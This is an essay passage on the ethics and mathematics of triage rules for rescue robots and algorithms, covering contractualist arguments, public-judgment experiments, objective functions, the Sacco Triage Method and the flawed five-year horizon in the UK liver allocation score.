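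The argument has an important limit for present machines. A medic who can override the robot will see the person it is about to leave, and if it would be wrong for her to leave that person, she should apparently stop the robot. A programmer who foresees this gains nothing by writing the rule. Francis and Karhu suggest that the Reduction to Acts Thesis may fail only where nobody can intervene later. They also suggest a bolder reply, that people who have held a fair lottery should abide by the result and so may leave the robot alone. Medics made the treatment decisions in the 2026 DARPA final, and if the more cautious reply is right, the programmers of such a system have no more licence than a medic.

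A rule also differs from a choice because people can learn of it and react. Francis and Karhu imagine police robots that answer every kidnapping with lethal force. If kidnappers know this, there may be no kidnappings, though it would be wrong for a person to order such an attack. In a disaster, a published rule that drones search the largest groups first would give people a reason to gather, which might speed up the rescue but might also draw too many people into an unsafe building.

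### Agreement beforehand, and people who know they will lose

Taurek's island example, in which the owners of a rescue ship could have agreed in advance to save the larger number, also relies on people's prospects beforehand. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) examines Frick's attempt to build a general theory on this idea. Suppose a virus threatens a million children. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health scores 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Frick would choose the second, although about a thousand children would die, because he could tell every family that it gave their child the better prospects.

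He would reject a third vaccine, which also fails a thousand children, because doctors can identify those children in advance from their genes. Nobody could truthfully tell their parents that the children ever had good prospects.

Some people can tell before an earthquake that a triage rule would put them at a disadvantage. For example, a robot might be able to raise the chance of survival of a woman with advanced heart disease by 30 percentage points, and that of her healthy neighbour by 50. If both need the only robot, a rule of maximising expected survivors always sends it to the neighbour. A coin toss would raise the woman's chance by 15 points. She knows about her heart disease in advance, so she has no self-interested reason to accept the rule. A wheelchair user on the sixth floor and a farmer two valleys from the drone base are in a similar position under a rule that counts rescues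 per hour.

Someone defending the rule might ask the woman to imagine not knowing which of the two she was. She would then expect to gain 25 points from the rule and 20 from the coin, so she would choose the rule. But she would have agreed to it without knowing about her own illness, and it is doubtful that such an agreement binds her now. A rule favouring the young raises a further difficulty, because people who are already 75 when a service adopts it will be disadvantaged without ever having benefited from it, even though, as Persad and colleagues point out, everyone was young once.

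Rüger's main objection is that Frick's theory gives ignorance too much weight. Suppose doctors test every child's genes for the third vaccine and then a computer failure destroys the names. Exactly a thousand children would still die, but each family again faces a 0.1% risk, so Frick must allow a vaccine he had forbidden. In Rüger's second case, a villain holds 26 hostages in boxes. You must let him either kill the one in the weakest box or disfigure the other 25, which leaves them at 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, you should save her under Frick's theory. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected score is 9.62 with the killing and 9.52 with the disfigurement, so under the same theory you should let someone die. Rüger doesn't see why it should matter whether the boxes are opaque.

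His example compares a death with lesser injuries. It has less force where everyone stands to lose a life, as in most choices between casualties with red tags, but it does bear on any triage formula that lets many saved limbs outweigh a life. It also suggests that a rescue service has an incentive not to check whom its rule disadvantages, because it could then go on saying that the rule was everyone's best bet. Frick excuses ignorance only when finding out would be too burdensome, and comparing a drone's range with a map of where people live takes little effort. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* goes further and argues that only objective risk should weaken a person's complaint, not mere lack of knowledge. On that view, the farmer's complaint is no weaker because the programmer didn't know the farmer's address.

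People may be owed compensation for harm even when the risk was a fair gamble. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that a theory based on people's prospects beforehand cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated, since each of them already had a good bet. Francis and Karhu themselves claim only that such prospects count in a rule's favour. They mention an ambulance whose software would prevent it from braking for a pedestrian whenever stopping would lead to more deaths on board. Everyone might be safer on average with such ambulances on the road, but most people would still find them intolerable.

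### Giving the decision to something without duties

Francis and Karhu think programmers have more freedom because machines have no duties. The philosopher Linda Eggert, who writes about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, thinks the same fact is a reason to hesitate before handing over the decision at all. A right not to be harmed normally corresponds to somebody's duty not to harm. Suppose a self-driving car runs over and kills a pedestrian, and it acted too independently for anyone to trace the death to a human breach of duty. The car has no duties either, so it is unclear who violated her right. Eggert is dissatisfied both with calling the death bad luck, like a death in a landslide, and with saying that something without duties can violate a right. She also thinks it is not enough to build a car that behaves as if it had duties.

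This puzzle is mostly resolved when a robot fails to rescue someone. The earthquake injured the casualty, and she has no right to be reached first. She does have a claim to fair consideration from the rescue service, which can have duties. If its robot passed her by because of a careless rule, the service wronged her. The puzzle fully remains if the robot injures her, for example by dragging her when her spine is broken.

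Eggert also argues that people and machines may need different principles. A passenger may put her own life before a stranger's, but a government that regulates cars must treat both lives as equal. This argument does apply to rescue. A medic may refuse to enter a building that is about to collapse, but a robot has no life to protect, so a rule can send it in without placing an unreasonable burden on anyone. A rule that let the robot refuse, as a medic may, would waste this advantage.

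On accountability, Eggert separates punishment from compensation. Punishment needs a culprit, but a fund or a manufacturer can compensate victims without one. She grants that, other things being equal, it is better if someone can answer for wrongs. But she thinks it would be fetishistic to prefer more harm merely so that someone can answer for it. The same reasoning applies to deaths that a rescue robot could have prevented.

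Her objection about moral receptiveness, the capacity to notice what is morally at stake, reason about a new situation and care about getting it right, applies fully to rescue. She argues that some decisions should be difficult, and that we owe it to one another to entrust them only to agents who can find them difficult. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) makes a similar point with Sartre's student, who was torn between staying with his mother and going to fight. If he had decided easily, we would think something was wrong with him. A machine that maximises a score sends help to a casualty scoring 0.501 over one scoring 0.499 as readily as it would choose 0.9 over 0.1.

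However, rescuers using START already follow fixed steps, partly so that they need not agonise over each person. Few people think a medic wrongs a casualty by tying on a black tag according to the protocol without deliberating. But she can depart from the protocol if something looks wrong, and that ability probably matters more to the casualty than her distress.

### How people judge human and robot rescuers

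Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) tested whether the public holds robots to different standards than humans. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, they report seven experiments with 3,752 people in all, plus a web survey of about 19,000. In the basic story, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three end up in cold water. A human or robot lifeguard has time to rescue either the fisherman or the pair. Earlier experiments had mostly compared killing one person with doing nothing. This story is closer to triage because the lifeguard rescues somebody either way.

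In the first experiment, with 216 Finnish speakers, people approved of a robot that saved the two drunks about one point less, on a seven-point scale, than of a robot that saved the fisherman. The difference for a human lifeguard was 0.3 points, too small to rule out chance. In the web survey, which asked only about a robot, saving the fisherman averaged 6.3 out of 7 for acceptability and saving the drunks averaged 2.9. When a motor fault had caused the crash, saving one person averaged 4.9 and saving two averaged 5.1, a weak preference for the larger number.

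Later experiments separated the effect of the victims' guilt from the effect of how many were saved. In one, 912 English speakers rated a robot that saved one drunk fisherman and left two sober boaters to drown 0.69 points lower than a human who did the same. They rated robot and human alike for saving two drunk people instead of one sober man. A Czech replication with 811 people found gaps of 0.76 points in the first case and 0.40 in the second. In the last experiment, with 915 people, all the victims were equally guilty or equally innocent. Participants then preferred saving two, and marked a robot down by 0.49 points more than a human for saving only one.

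The gap between robots and humans did not always appear. When 446 people considered a scenario with only one motorboater, they strongly preferred saving the fisherman, whether the lifeguard was a human or a robot. In the data Sundvall and colleagues pooled, participants rated robots 0.29 standard deviations lower than humans for saving the guilty and about the same for saving the innocent. So people seem to apply the same norms to both but forgive a robot less for breaking them. In the University of Helsinki's *Robots as rescuers are not allowed to make mistakes*, Sundvall suggests that people may see a human's bad decision as an understandable lapse and a robot's as a programming error.

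If that is the reason, it should matter whether people have the programmers in mind. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested this on 1,002 US adults. In their scenario, a mine train with four people aboard will crash and kill them unless someone diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen. In the fourth version, the questions were about programming a robot to divert it.

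| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Mentioning engineers lowered approval of the robot by about ten points. The comparison between the repairman and the engineers, which is the closest to one between a medic and a programmer, shows a drop of about eight points on each question, at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.050 and 0.058). Chen and Xie suggest that people may dislike turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or may dislike giving the task to a machine. The written answers give some support to the second explanation. The share complaining that robots lack moral agency rose from 7.6% for the plain robot to 12.4% for the programmed one, though it was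 only 5.6% when the questions were about the engineers. A language model sorted the answers, so the pattern is tentative.

These participants tend to disagree with Francis and Karhu, who give programmers more latitude than people on the spot. The experiment does not refute Francis and Karhu, because it concerns killing rather than rescue, and nobody told participants that the miner on the side rail might as easily have been on the train. Sundvall's lifeguard does rescue people, but his team asked only about a single decision, not the rule behind it. Neither experiment therefore tested how people judge a rescue policy adopted for strangers who all face the same risk.

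These results help predict how the public will react. If a rescue service's robot saves two culprits and lets an innocent man drown, the service should expect more anger than if a lifeguard had done the same, and if it loses public trust, it may have to stop using robots. The results are much weaker evidence of what the robot ought to do. Participants knew for certain who was drunk, which no drone would, and leaving culprits until last isn't fair just because a majority wants it. Participants also rated saving two lives barely higher than saving one after a motor fault, which is another reason to be wary of copying the ratings into a formula.

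### Keeping the choice with people

One response is to let machines find and assess casualties but leave the choice between them to medics. A medic can consider facts that no programmer foresaw, such as a trapped father begging her to take his daughter first, and can explain her decision to the family afterwards. If she makes a terrible exception, it affects only that case, whereas machines following a rule would repeat it wherever the same readings occurred.

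Leaving the choice to a medic delays treatment. Suppose a robot has found two people who are bleeding and carries one tourniquet. If the tourniquet's chance of saving either person falls by two percentage points a minute, and a medic needs five minutes to study the video and reply, the wait leads to about one more death in every ten such decisions. Her judgement would have to improve the outcome by more than that, or be worth that much for its own sake. This may well be so when the robot's readings are poor, but it is less likely when both casualties are plainly visible and their injuries differ a great deal.

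Under rubble or in a tunnel the radio may fail, so someone has to decide beforehand whether a robot that has lost contact should wait, turn back for a signal or use the tourniquet. If it waits, both people may bleed to death beside it because of a rule a programmer wrote. An incident commander could bring the rule closer to a rescuer's choice by setting the robot's priorities at the entrance, when she already knows that the building is a school and that a second crew is an hour away. The robot would still need instructions for whatever she had not thought of.

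## How priorities are written as an objective function

To give a machine triage priorities, somebody has to write them as a formula and supply every number in it. A medic told by an incident commander to get the worst cases out of a collapsed school first, but not to waste the ambulance, would know roughly what she meant. For a machine, the formula has to define "worst" and "waste".

Most of these formulas have the same form. For each possible action *a*, the machine multiplies the probability of each outcome, P(outcome | *a*), by its utility, U(outcome), which is a number for how good the outcome is. It then adds up the results and picks the action with the highest sum. If U is the number of people who live, the sum is the expected number of survivors. *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* assigns P to whoever builds the prediction model and U to whoever makes the decision, and holds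 that neither quantity determines the other.

### One ambulance and three casualties

Suppose one ambulance can take a single casualty away now, another in 30 minutes and the last in 60. The chances of survival depend on when each person leaves:

| Casualty | Leaves now | Leaves after 30 minutes | Leaves after 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Y | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Z | 20% | 2% | 0% |

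There are six possible orders:

| Order | X's chance | Y's chance | Z's chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y, X, Z | 85% | 60% | 0% | 1.45 |
| Y, Z, X | 80% | 60% | 2% | 1.42 |
| Z, Y, X (sickest first) | 80% | 30% | 20% | 1.30 |
| X, Y, Z (healthiest first) | 90% | 30% | 0% | 1.20 |
| Z, X, Y | 85% | 10% | 20% | 1.15 |
| X, Z, Y | 90% | 10% | 2% | 1.02 |

A machine that maximises expected survivors sends Y first, because the first half-hour of waiting lowers Y's chance of survival by 30 percentage points, Z's by 18 and X's by five. Compared with that order, taking the sickest first leads to about one extra death in every seven such incidents, and taking the healthiest first leads to about one in every four.

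Some software ranks casualties by urgency alone. *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation* describes a model that orders them by how long they would survive without treatment. The casualty who would die soonest would go first under that ranking, however little an ambulance could do for them.

The order with the best total leaves Z no chance. Someone who finds this unacceptable could give Z's survival more weight, rank fairness above the total, forbid any order that abandons a person, or draw lots.

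### Weighted sums

If X and Y have a weight of 1 and Z has a weight of *w*, the order Y, X, Z still scores 1.45, while Z, Y, X scores 1.1 + 0.2*w*, so Z goes first when *w* is above 1.75. An official who set *w* at 1.5 to help people like Z would not change the order in this case, but setting it at 2 would move Z from last to first.

The extra weight can also go to whoever is worst off, without naming anyone. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, discuss the formula (1 − λ) × (everyone's total) + λ × (the lowest individual share). Raising λ from 0 to 1 shifts the priority from the total alone to the worst-off person alone. For the three casualties, Z goes first once λ passes 3/7, which is equivalent to the same weight of 1.75. Chen and Hooker object that it is hard to say what a particular λ means or why it should be 3/7 and not 1/3.

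Chen and Hooker prefer a parameter, Δ, in the same units as the benefit. Anyone whose share is within Δ of the lowest gets some priority, so a hospital board could at least discuss whether patients two years better off than the worst-off should count as badly off too. They tested this on 33 groups of heart, hip and kidney patients competing for one budget, using data they describe as outdated. When Δ was close to zero, the best plan funded every pacemaker and no dialysis, and patients averaged 7.5 quality-adjusted years of life. At a Δ of 14 years, it funded all the dialysis and no pacemakers, and the average fell to 5.9. Changing Δ can also have effects that people don't expect, even if they understand what it means. At 15 years the average rose again to 6.3, because a treatment goes to all of a group or none of it, and small changes can tip whole groups in or out.

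Engineers often have to fill in such numbers before anyone with authority has discussed them. Canal, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment*, imagine software that looks at drone images and helps a human decide what to do about each casualty. They score every combination of condition and response by its cost, so lower is better:

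| True condition | No action | Send medics | Evacuate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Delayed | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Immediate | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Expectant | 50 | 10 | 20 |

Canal and colleagues made these costs up for illustration and say that a domain expert should set the real ones. The costs determine how sure the software must be before it evacuates someone. Suppose it is certain that a man is either "delayed" or "immediate", and gives "immediate" a probability of *p*. Sending medics has an expected cost of 5*p* and evacuating him has an expected cost of 30(1 − *p*), so evacuation is better only when *p* is above 86%. If the 5 in the table were a 10, the threshold would be 75%. The bottom row also departs from START, since sending medics has the lowest cost for an expectant casualty. Each row covers one person and doesn't account for who else those medics could be treating.

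In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, from a US national security commission, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) say that choosing weights, or leaving a factor out, puts values into a system. Some person or organisation, they say, has to make those choices. They advise agencies to record the weights and their justification and have suitable experts review them. That would at least have let a surgeon see the 5, though the advice does not settle whether the surgeon should choose it.

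### Lexical priority

A lexical ordering uses a second consideration only to break ties in the first, so it doesn't have to specify how much of one is worth giving up for the other. If the lowest individual chance comes first and the total second, the ambulance takes Z, then Y, then X, because every other order leaves someone with a chance of 10% or less.

Two options rarely tie on the first consideration, so designers who want the second to matter sort people into broad groups. The *Smart Medical Evacuation Support System for the Military* ranks soldiers for evacuation by triage colour and can use a computed chance of survival to rank those of the same colour. Its developers defined that chance so that red covers 1–50% and yellow 51–99%, and they first fitted it to 7,200 generated combinations of heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. A score of 40% is therefore a position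 within the red group on a scale the developers chose, not a record that 40 in 100 such soldiers survived.

Programmers can also imitate a lexical ordering with a very large weight. Aringhieri, Bigharaz and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in ambulance routing for post disaster management*, plan routes for ambulances that take red patients to hospital and treat green ones on the spot. Each green patient has a priority score, and the computer minimises

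α × (minutes until the last red patient reaches hospital) − (total score of the green patients treated).

The weight on each minute of the longest red wait, α, is one more than the sum of all the green scores. If seven green patients have scores adding up to 70, α is 71, and cutting a single minute from the longest red wait outweighs treating all seven. A second version of the formula puts the green patients first. Neither version requires anyone to decide how many green patients are worth a minute of a red patient's time, but both imply an extreme trade-off. In the test cases, a random generator picked 5, 10 or 15 as each green patient's score, so a real dispatcher would need some other way to set the scores.

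### Constraints and lotteries

A rescue service might tell the machine to maximise expected survivors while giving each of the three casualties at least a 1% chance of survival. The best order then changes from Y, X, Z to Y, Z, X, which lowers expected survivors from 1.45 to 1.42. Z gains only two percentage points and X loses five, so this constraint is largely symbolic. With a 5% minimum, the machine has to take Z first, and expected survivors fall to 1.30. No order gives all three at least a 25% chance.

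This last problem is serious in a disaster. Aringhieri and colleagues require their ambulances to collect every red patient, and they set the time limits in their test cases so that this was possible. After a large earthquake it may be impossible, and then a program with that constraint has no solution. Horvitz and colleagues recommend limits that rule out unacceptable outcomes, but when every available outcome is unacceptable, someone must have decided beforehand which limit to relax.

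A lottery can meet the same minimum at a lower cost, provided that a chance in the draw counts towards it. The machine chooses at random between the order with the best total and the order that takes Z first:

| Minimum chance for everyone | Expected survivors, best fixed order | Probability that the lottery picks Z, Y, X | Expected survivors, best lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.42 | 5% | 1.44 |
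| 5% | 1.30 | 25% | 1.41 |
| 10% | 1.30 | 50% | 1.38 |
| 20% | 1.30 | 100% | 1.30 |

Guaranteeing Z a 10% chance of survival by lottery sacrifices half as much as always taking Z first. Someone who thinks, like Frick, that each step must be justifiable to the people it affects might not accept the lottery, because half the time Z loses the draw and is left to die.

Ten casualties can be evacuated in 3.6 million different orders, but a computer may not have to consider them all. Software for choosing citizens' assemblies faces a similar problem because there are far too many possible panels to list. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* explains that when fairness depends only on each person's chance of selection, a small set of panels is enough for the fairest possible lottery, and the algorithm builds that set one panel at a time. Triage software could probably treat orders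 of evacuation in the same way. However, neither an algorithm nor medical records can supply the minimum chance each casualty should have.

### The Sacco Triage Method

The best-documented attempt to run triage on an explicit objective function is the Sacco Triage Method. William Sacco, Michael Navin and their colleagues conceived it shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and published a precise formulation in 2005. Navin, Sacco and McGHI (2009), in *Application of a New Resource-Constrained Triage Method to Military-Age Victims*, adapt it to soldiers. They dismiss the traditional goal, "doing the greatest good for the greatest number", as unmeasurable and maximise expected survivors instead. The method works like this:

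1. A medic gives each casualty 0 to 4 points for each of breathing rate, pulse and best response to a command or to pain. The total, from 0 to 12, is the RPM score. Someone who takes 30 breaths a minute (3 points), has a pulse of 130 (3) and pulls away from a painful pinch (2) scores 8.
2. A formula turns the score into a chance of survival. For gunshot wounds it is 1/(1 + e^−(0.70 × RPM − 4.70)), which gives 71% for a score of 8 and about 54% for a score of 7.
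3. A table predicts how the score will fall if the casualty waits.
4. The medic or a dispatcher enters how many people the available vehicles can take in each period.
5. A computer finds the plan with the most expected survivors.

Let V(*s*, *t*) be the number of people with score *s* who leave in period *t*, and P(*s*, *t*) their chance of survival if they leave then. The computer maximises the sum of P(*s*, *t*) × V(*s*, *t*), subject to two constraints. No more people may leave in a period than there are places in the vehicles, and no more people with a given score may leave than are at the scene. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves in seconds, so a dispatcher can run it again whenever another ambulance arrives.

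Navin and colleagues fitted the survival formula to data from the Pennsylvania trauma registry. For gunshot wounds at the scene, they used 4,156 people, of whom 695 died. These patients had all reached a major trauma centre, so the same scores would probably mean worse odds of survival where hospitals are overwhelmed.

The deterioration table is based on expert opinion because there wasn't enough data. Eleven trauma specialists, including surgeons, nurses and paramedics, each estimated how an untreated patient's score would change every half-hour for six hours. They estimated again after seeing one another's anonymous estimates and reasons, and Navin and colleagues took the median. On these estimates, a gunshot casualty with a score of 8 stays at 8 for an hour. One with a score of 7 drops to 5 within half an hour, which cuts their chance of survival from 54% to 23%, so the person who scores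 7 leaves first. Priorities also change over time. When the whole journey to definitive care takes 90 minutes, the first vehicles take people scoring 5 to 7, but an hour later those with 8 or 9 go first because the others have become too unlikely to survive.

In simulations with 60 gunshot casualties, half of them "immediate" under START and half "delayed", the method did far better than START:

| Casualties moved every half-hour | Expected survivors, Sacco | Expected survivors, START |
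|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.0 | 10.5–12.2 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 5.2–7.9 |
| 6 | 11.2 | 0.8–4.3 |

START's results span a range because it does not specify which red-tagged patients to move first. When vehicles can move only six people every half-hour, START spends two and a half hours on the 30 worst cases, few of whom could survive, while people with good prospects deteriorate. But the simulation scored both methods with the same survival and deterioration figures that the optimiser had used to make its plan, so START could not have outscored it. The size of the gap depends heavily on eleven people's estimates.

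Other researchers have reached the same qualitative result. *Resource-Based Patient Prioritization in Mass-Casualty Incidents* criticises START for keeping a fixed order of priority whatever resources are available. *ReSTART* (2014) proposes giving delayed patients higher priority as ambulances become scarcer. *Recent Advances in Disaster Emergency Response Planning* (2025) reviews work by Shin and Lee, who also let a computer choose each patient's hospital based on how busy the hospitals currently are. All these models need a reliable count of vehicles and casualties, which a rescuer may not have in the first half-hour.

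In a field exercise with 99 simulated casualties, Sacco scores were 91.7% accurate and START tags were 71.0% accurate, according to the review *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*. The responders still preferred START, which they wrongly believed was faster and more accurate.

The linear programme can leave someone like Z until last every time. A rescue service could prevent this by adding a weight or a minimum chance, but Navin and colleagues did not. *Application of Patient Age-Dependent Sacco Triage Method to Victims with Blunt Injuries* (Waddell and Navin, 2017) takes age into account, but the aim is still to maximise expected survivors. Age is therefore used to estimate the chance of survival, and a young person's life is given no extra value.

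### Rewards for machines that learn

The Sacco computer works out a plan from a formula. A machine that learns by trial and error instead gets a reward after each step and gradually finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. Programmers usually set these rewards by hand. A drone delivering medicine might lose 10 points for each minute of delay, but Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, ask why it should be 10 rather than 50. They propose taking rewards from mathematical models that specialists in the field already use, and they compared the two approaches in three simulated settings. Each setting had five maps of 20 by 20 squares, and on each map they tested five hand-written rewards against one based on a model.

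In the disaster setting, a drone chose a route for dropping aid. One programmer wrote the hand-set rewards and adjusted them over five attempts. The best version gave 10 points for entering a badly hit square, 100 for reaching the destination and −1 for any other move. The model-based reward used Song and Park's equations for predicting deaths, people affected and damage costs from a region's GDP, area and population. Rigley and colleagues multiplied the three predictions to score each square.

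The model-based drone relieved more total damage than the average drone with a hand-written reward on four maps out of five, and more damage per square on three. On some maps, the drone with the best hand-written reward outperformed it. These results only weakly support the model, because Rigley and colleagues measured damage with the same formula they had used to train the model-based drone.

The second drone crossed a game reserve. With a reward based on a standard predator-prey model, it disturbed no animals on any map, while the hand-written rewards led to significantly more disturbance. The third carried a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest. Its reward followed a published survival curve, 0.549 × *t*^−0.584, where *t* is the delay in minutes, which gives the patient a 21% chance of survival after five minutes and 14% after ten. Because the whole task was to arrive quickly, this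 reward only matched the best hand-written one, which deducted a point for every move.

The survival curve answers the question about 10 and 50 because it shows how much a minute's delay actually lowers the chance of survival. The disaster formula is a much weaker guide. Song and Park estimated how GDP and population relate to deaths and costs, but Rigley and colleagues chose to multiply the results, assuming that all three are equally important. Doubling the predicted damage to property therefore raises a square's score as much as doubling the predicted deaths. Few rescuers would agree with that weighting, and Song and Park's data could not have shown whether it was right.

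Learning machines also usually discount later rewards. In the disaster scenario, each further step multiplied a reward by 0.96, so help delivered on the twentieth move counted for about 46% as much as help on the first. Rigley and colleagues set this discount partly by hand and partly with a software package that searches for settings that make learning work well. In a real rescue, the discount would affect how much weight the machine gives to people far from the base, which is easy to overlook because it looks like a technical setting.

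### Turning experts' words into probabilities

All these formulas assume that the machine knows what condition people are in. Team Chiron's robots often did not, so the team added its Bayesian network. In *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage*, Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2026) explain that they relied on interviews with experts because they could find no suitable public data to learn from. The engineers asked which visible signs matter most and how they are related. They then drew a network of those signs and wrote a table for each one, showing how its probabilities depend on the signs that influence it. The experts looked for gaps in the draft and challenged its assumptions, and the engineers adjusted the tables by hand.

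The engineers used probabilities of 0.8 to 0.95 for "almost always", 0.4 to 0.6 for a moderate link, and a value close to the sign's usual frequency for a weak link. They gave closed eyes a probability of 0.7 after a head wound, which falls between the top two ranges. Rusiecki and colleagues acknowledge that the exact values are rules of thumb.

The network raised the robots' score from 25 to 61 points out of 132 in one field run, and from 16 to 45 out of 108 in another. It helped with some signs much more than others. For respiratory distress, the robots alone gave six answers, five of them correct, and with the network they gave 19, 16 of them correct. For speech, they went from three correct answers out of eight to seven out of 19, which is no more accurate. The sensors provided no data on head wounds, so the network inferred all 19 of its answers, 15 of them correct, from other signs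 and from the frequencies the engineers had entered. That result may reflect how common head wounds were among the actors and mannequins more than the network's ability to detect them.

The network estimates only what is wrong with people, so someone would still have to supply the value of treating them. But its probabilities could change who gets help first. Suppose that stopping a severe bleed raises a person's chance of survival by 40 percentage points, and a robot sees a woman who has lost a leg but cannot see whether she is bleeding. An expert has said that people with this injury "almost always" bleed severely, and might accept either 0.8 or 0.95 as the probability. Treating her would raise her chance of survival by an average of 32 points at 0.8 and 38 points at 0.95. If treating a man beside her would raise his chance by 35 points, a machine maximising expected survivors would send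 the medic to him at 0.8 and to her at 0.95.

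## How a formula can miss the values it was meant to carry

A rescue service could agree on its values, write them into a formula and still have a machine that puts the wrong people first. An unusually well-documented case is the British formula that has ranked patients for donated livers since 2018.

### The five-year horizon in the UK liver score

Until March 2018, a donated liver in the UK went to a transplant centre in the donor's region, and doctors there chose a patient mainly by need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, then introduced a national ranking for most livers from donors whose brains had died. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the expected results as more life-years gained from transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. For each liver, a computer works out every waiting adult's Transplant Benefit Score:

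expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant.

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer of a donor liver. The score is predicted survival after the operation minus predicted survival on the waiting list. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the statistical models behind the two predictions in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*.

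A score like this ought to favour the young, who have more years to gain. It does not, because both models stop counting after five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, trace the limit to the available data, since the developers had five-year records to hand and lacked longer ones. Two invented patients show the effect:

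| Expected years of life | 30-year-old | 60-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, without a transplant | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Next five years, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| **Gain within five years** | **1.1** | **2.6** |
| Whole life, without a transplant | 6 | 2 |
| Whole life, with a transplant | 35 | 17 |
| **Gain over a whole life** | **29** | **15** |

About 85% of patients live at least five years after a transplant, so nearly everyone's expected survival with a new liver is about 4.5 years out of five. That part of the score hardly varies, so the ranking depends mostly on how soon each patient would die without the operation. NHS Blood and Transplant had wanted the score to reflect more than need, but in practice it is close to the sickest-first rule that Persad and colleagues reject.

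A patient group warned in 2015 that the cap "diminishes the benefits for younger patients". In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, had discovered by accident that the score existed, that her doctors could not override it and that she could not appeal. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that over three financial years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver because the score ranked them as the patients who would benefit most, and 285 more had received one by other routes.

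Those figures show that the specialist overstated the problem, but they do not show that the score treats the young fairly, because they leave out how many people of that age were waiting and how ill those people were. A 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which seven patient charities quote in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), is better evidence. It found that older patients not ill enough to qualify for the list could outscore many younger patients with severe disease. Waiting times are harder to interpret. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* repeats a BBC figure that younger patients wait 156 days longer on average than people over 60, but agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* reports that the young waited longer under the old system too.

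A moderately longer horizon might not help the youngest patients much. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* puts the gain from a transplant at 4.9 years for people aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for anyone older. But these averages also count only the years within a limited follow-up, which lowers the figure for anyone who might live another 50 years. To count all the years a transplant might give a 25-year-old, a statistician would have to extrapolate decades beyond the records.

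The score sent livers to patients who were close to death, which was not the aim NHS Blood and Transplant had announced. The change came from a gap in the data, and nobody had debated it as a moral choice. Someone who counts lives and ignores the years left in them could still approve of the result, but it isn't clear that the score saved more lives. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list ranges from 6% to 12% since the scheme began, compared with 10% to 11% before.

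Statisticians re-estimated the score in October 2022, and in May 2023 they set one factor, whether the patient was already in hospital, to zero. The scheme also has a cruder safeguard, a lottery that sends about one liver in ten to a separate list. That list includes people with intractable itching, who may suffer terribly without being close to death. A committee then reviewed the whole scheme. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the committee's 2025 draft recommended a score based on need that would include quality of life, no unadjusted use of age, and an appeals process. Those changes would alter what the score is meant to achieve as well as how it is calculated. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reports that the review is complete and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the critical study, will help lead its implementation.

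### Horizons and proxies in a disaster

For any triage formula that counts survivors, somebody has to decide how long a casualty must live to count as one. Arrival at hospital is the easiest moment to record, but people freed from rubble can die days later, when substances from crushed muscle damage their kidneys. Suppose treatment on the spot would raise one man's chance of reaching hospital alive by 40 percentage points, but his chance of being alive a month later by only 10. For a woman nearby, the increases would be 25 and 22 points. A machine set to maximise "expected survivors" would treat the man first if survival is counted at arrival, but the woman first if it is counted at one month.

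Narayanan and colleagues argue that people who check an algorithm for unfairness pay too much attention to its inputs and too little to what it predicts. NHS Blood and Transplant publicised the patient and donor characteristics used in its score, but the harm to younger patients came from the score's five-year prediction target. A rescue service should therefore publish its definition of survival along with its list of sensors.

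Correcting a mistake in a disaster formula would also take much longer than in the liver scheme. The liver scheme has a monitoring committee and about a thousand new patients a year, yet re-estimating its score still took four years. A town might use its rescue robots once in a decade, and afterwards nobody may know who would have lived under a different rule. But a disaster formula rarely needs to forecast 30 years of life, and a hospital can find out within a month whether most casualties survived.

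### When a machine sees some people less clearly

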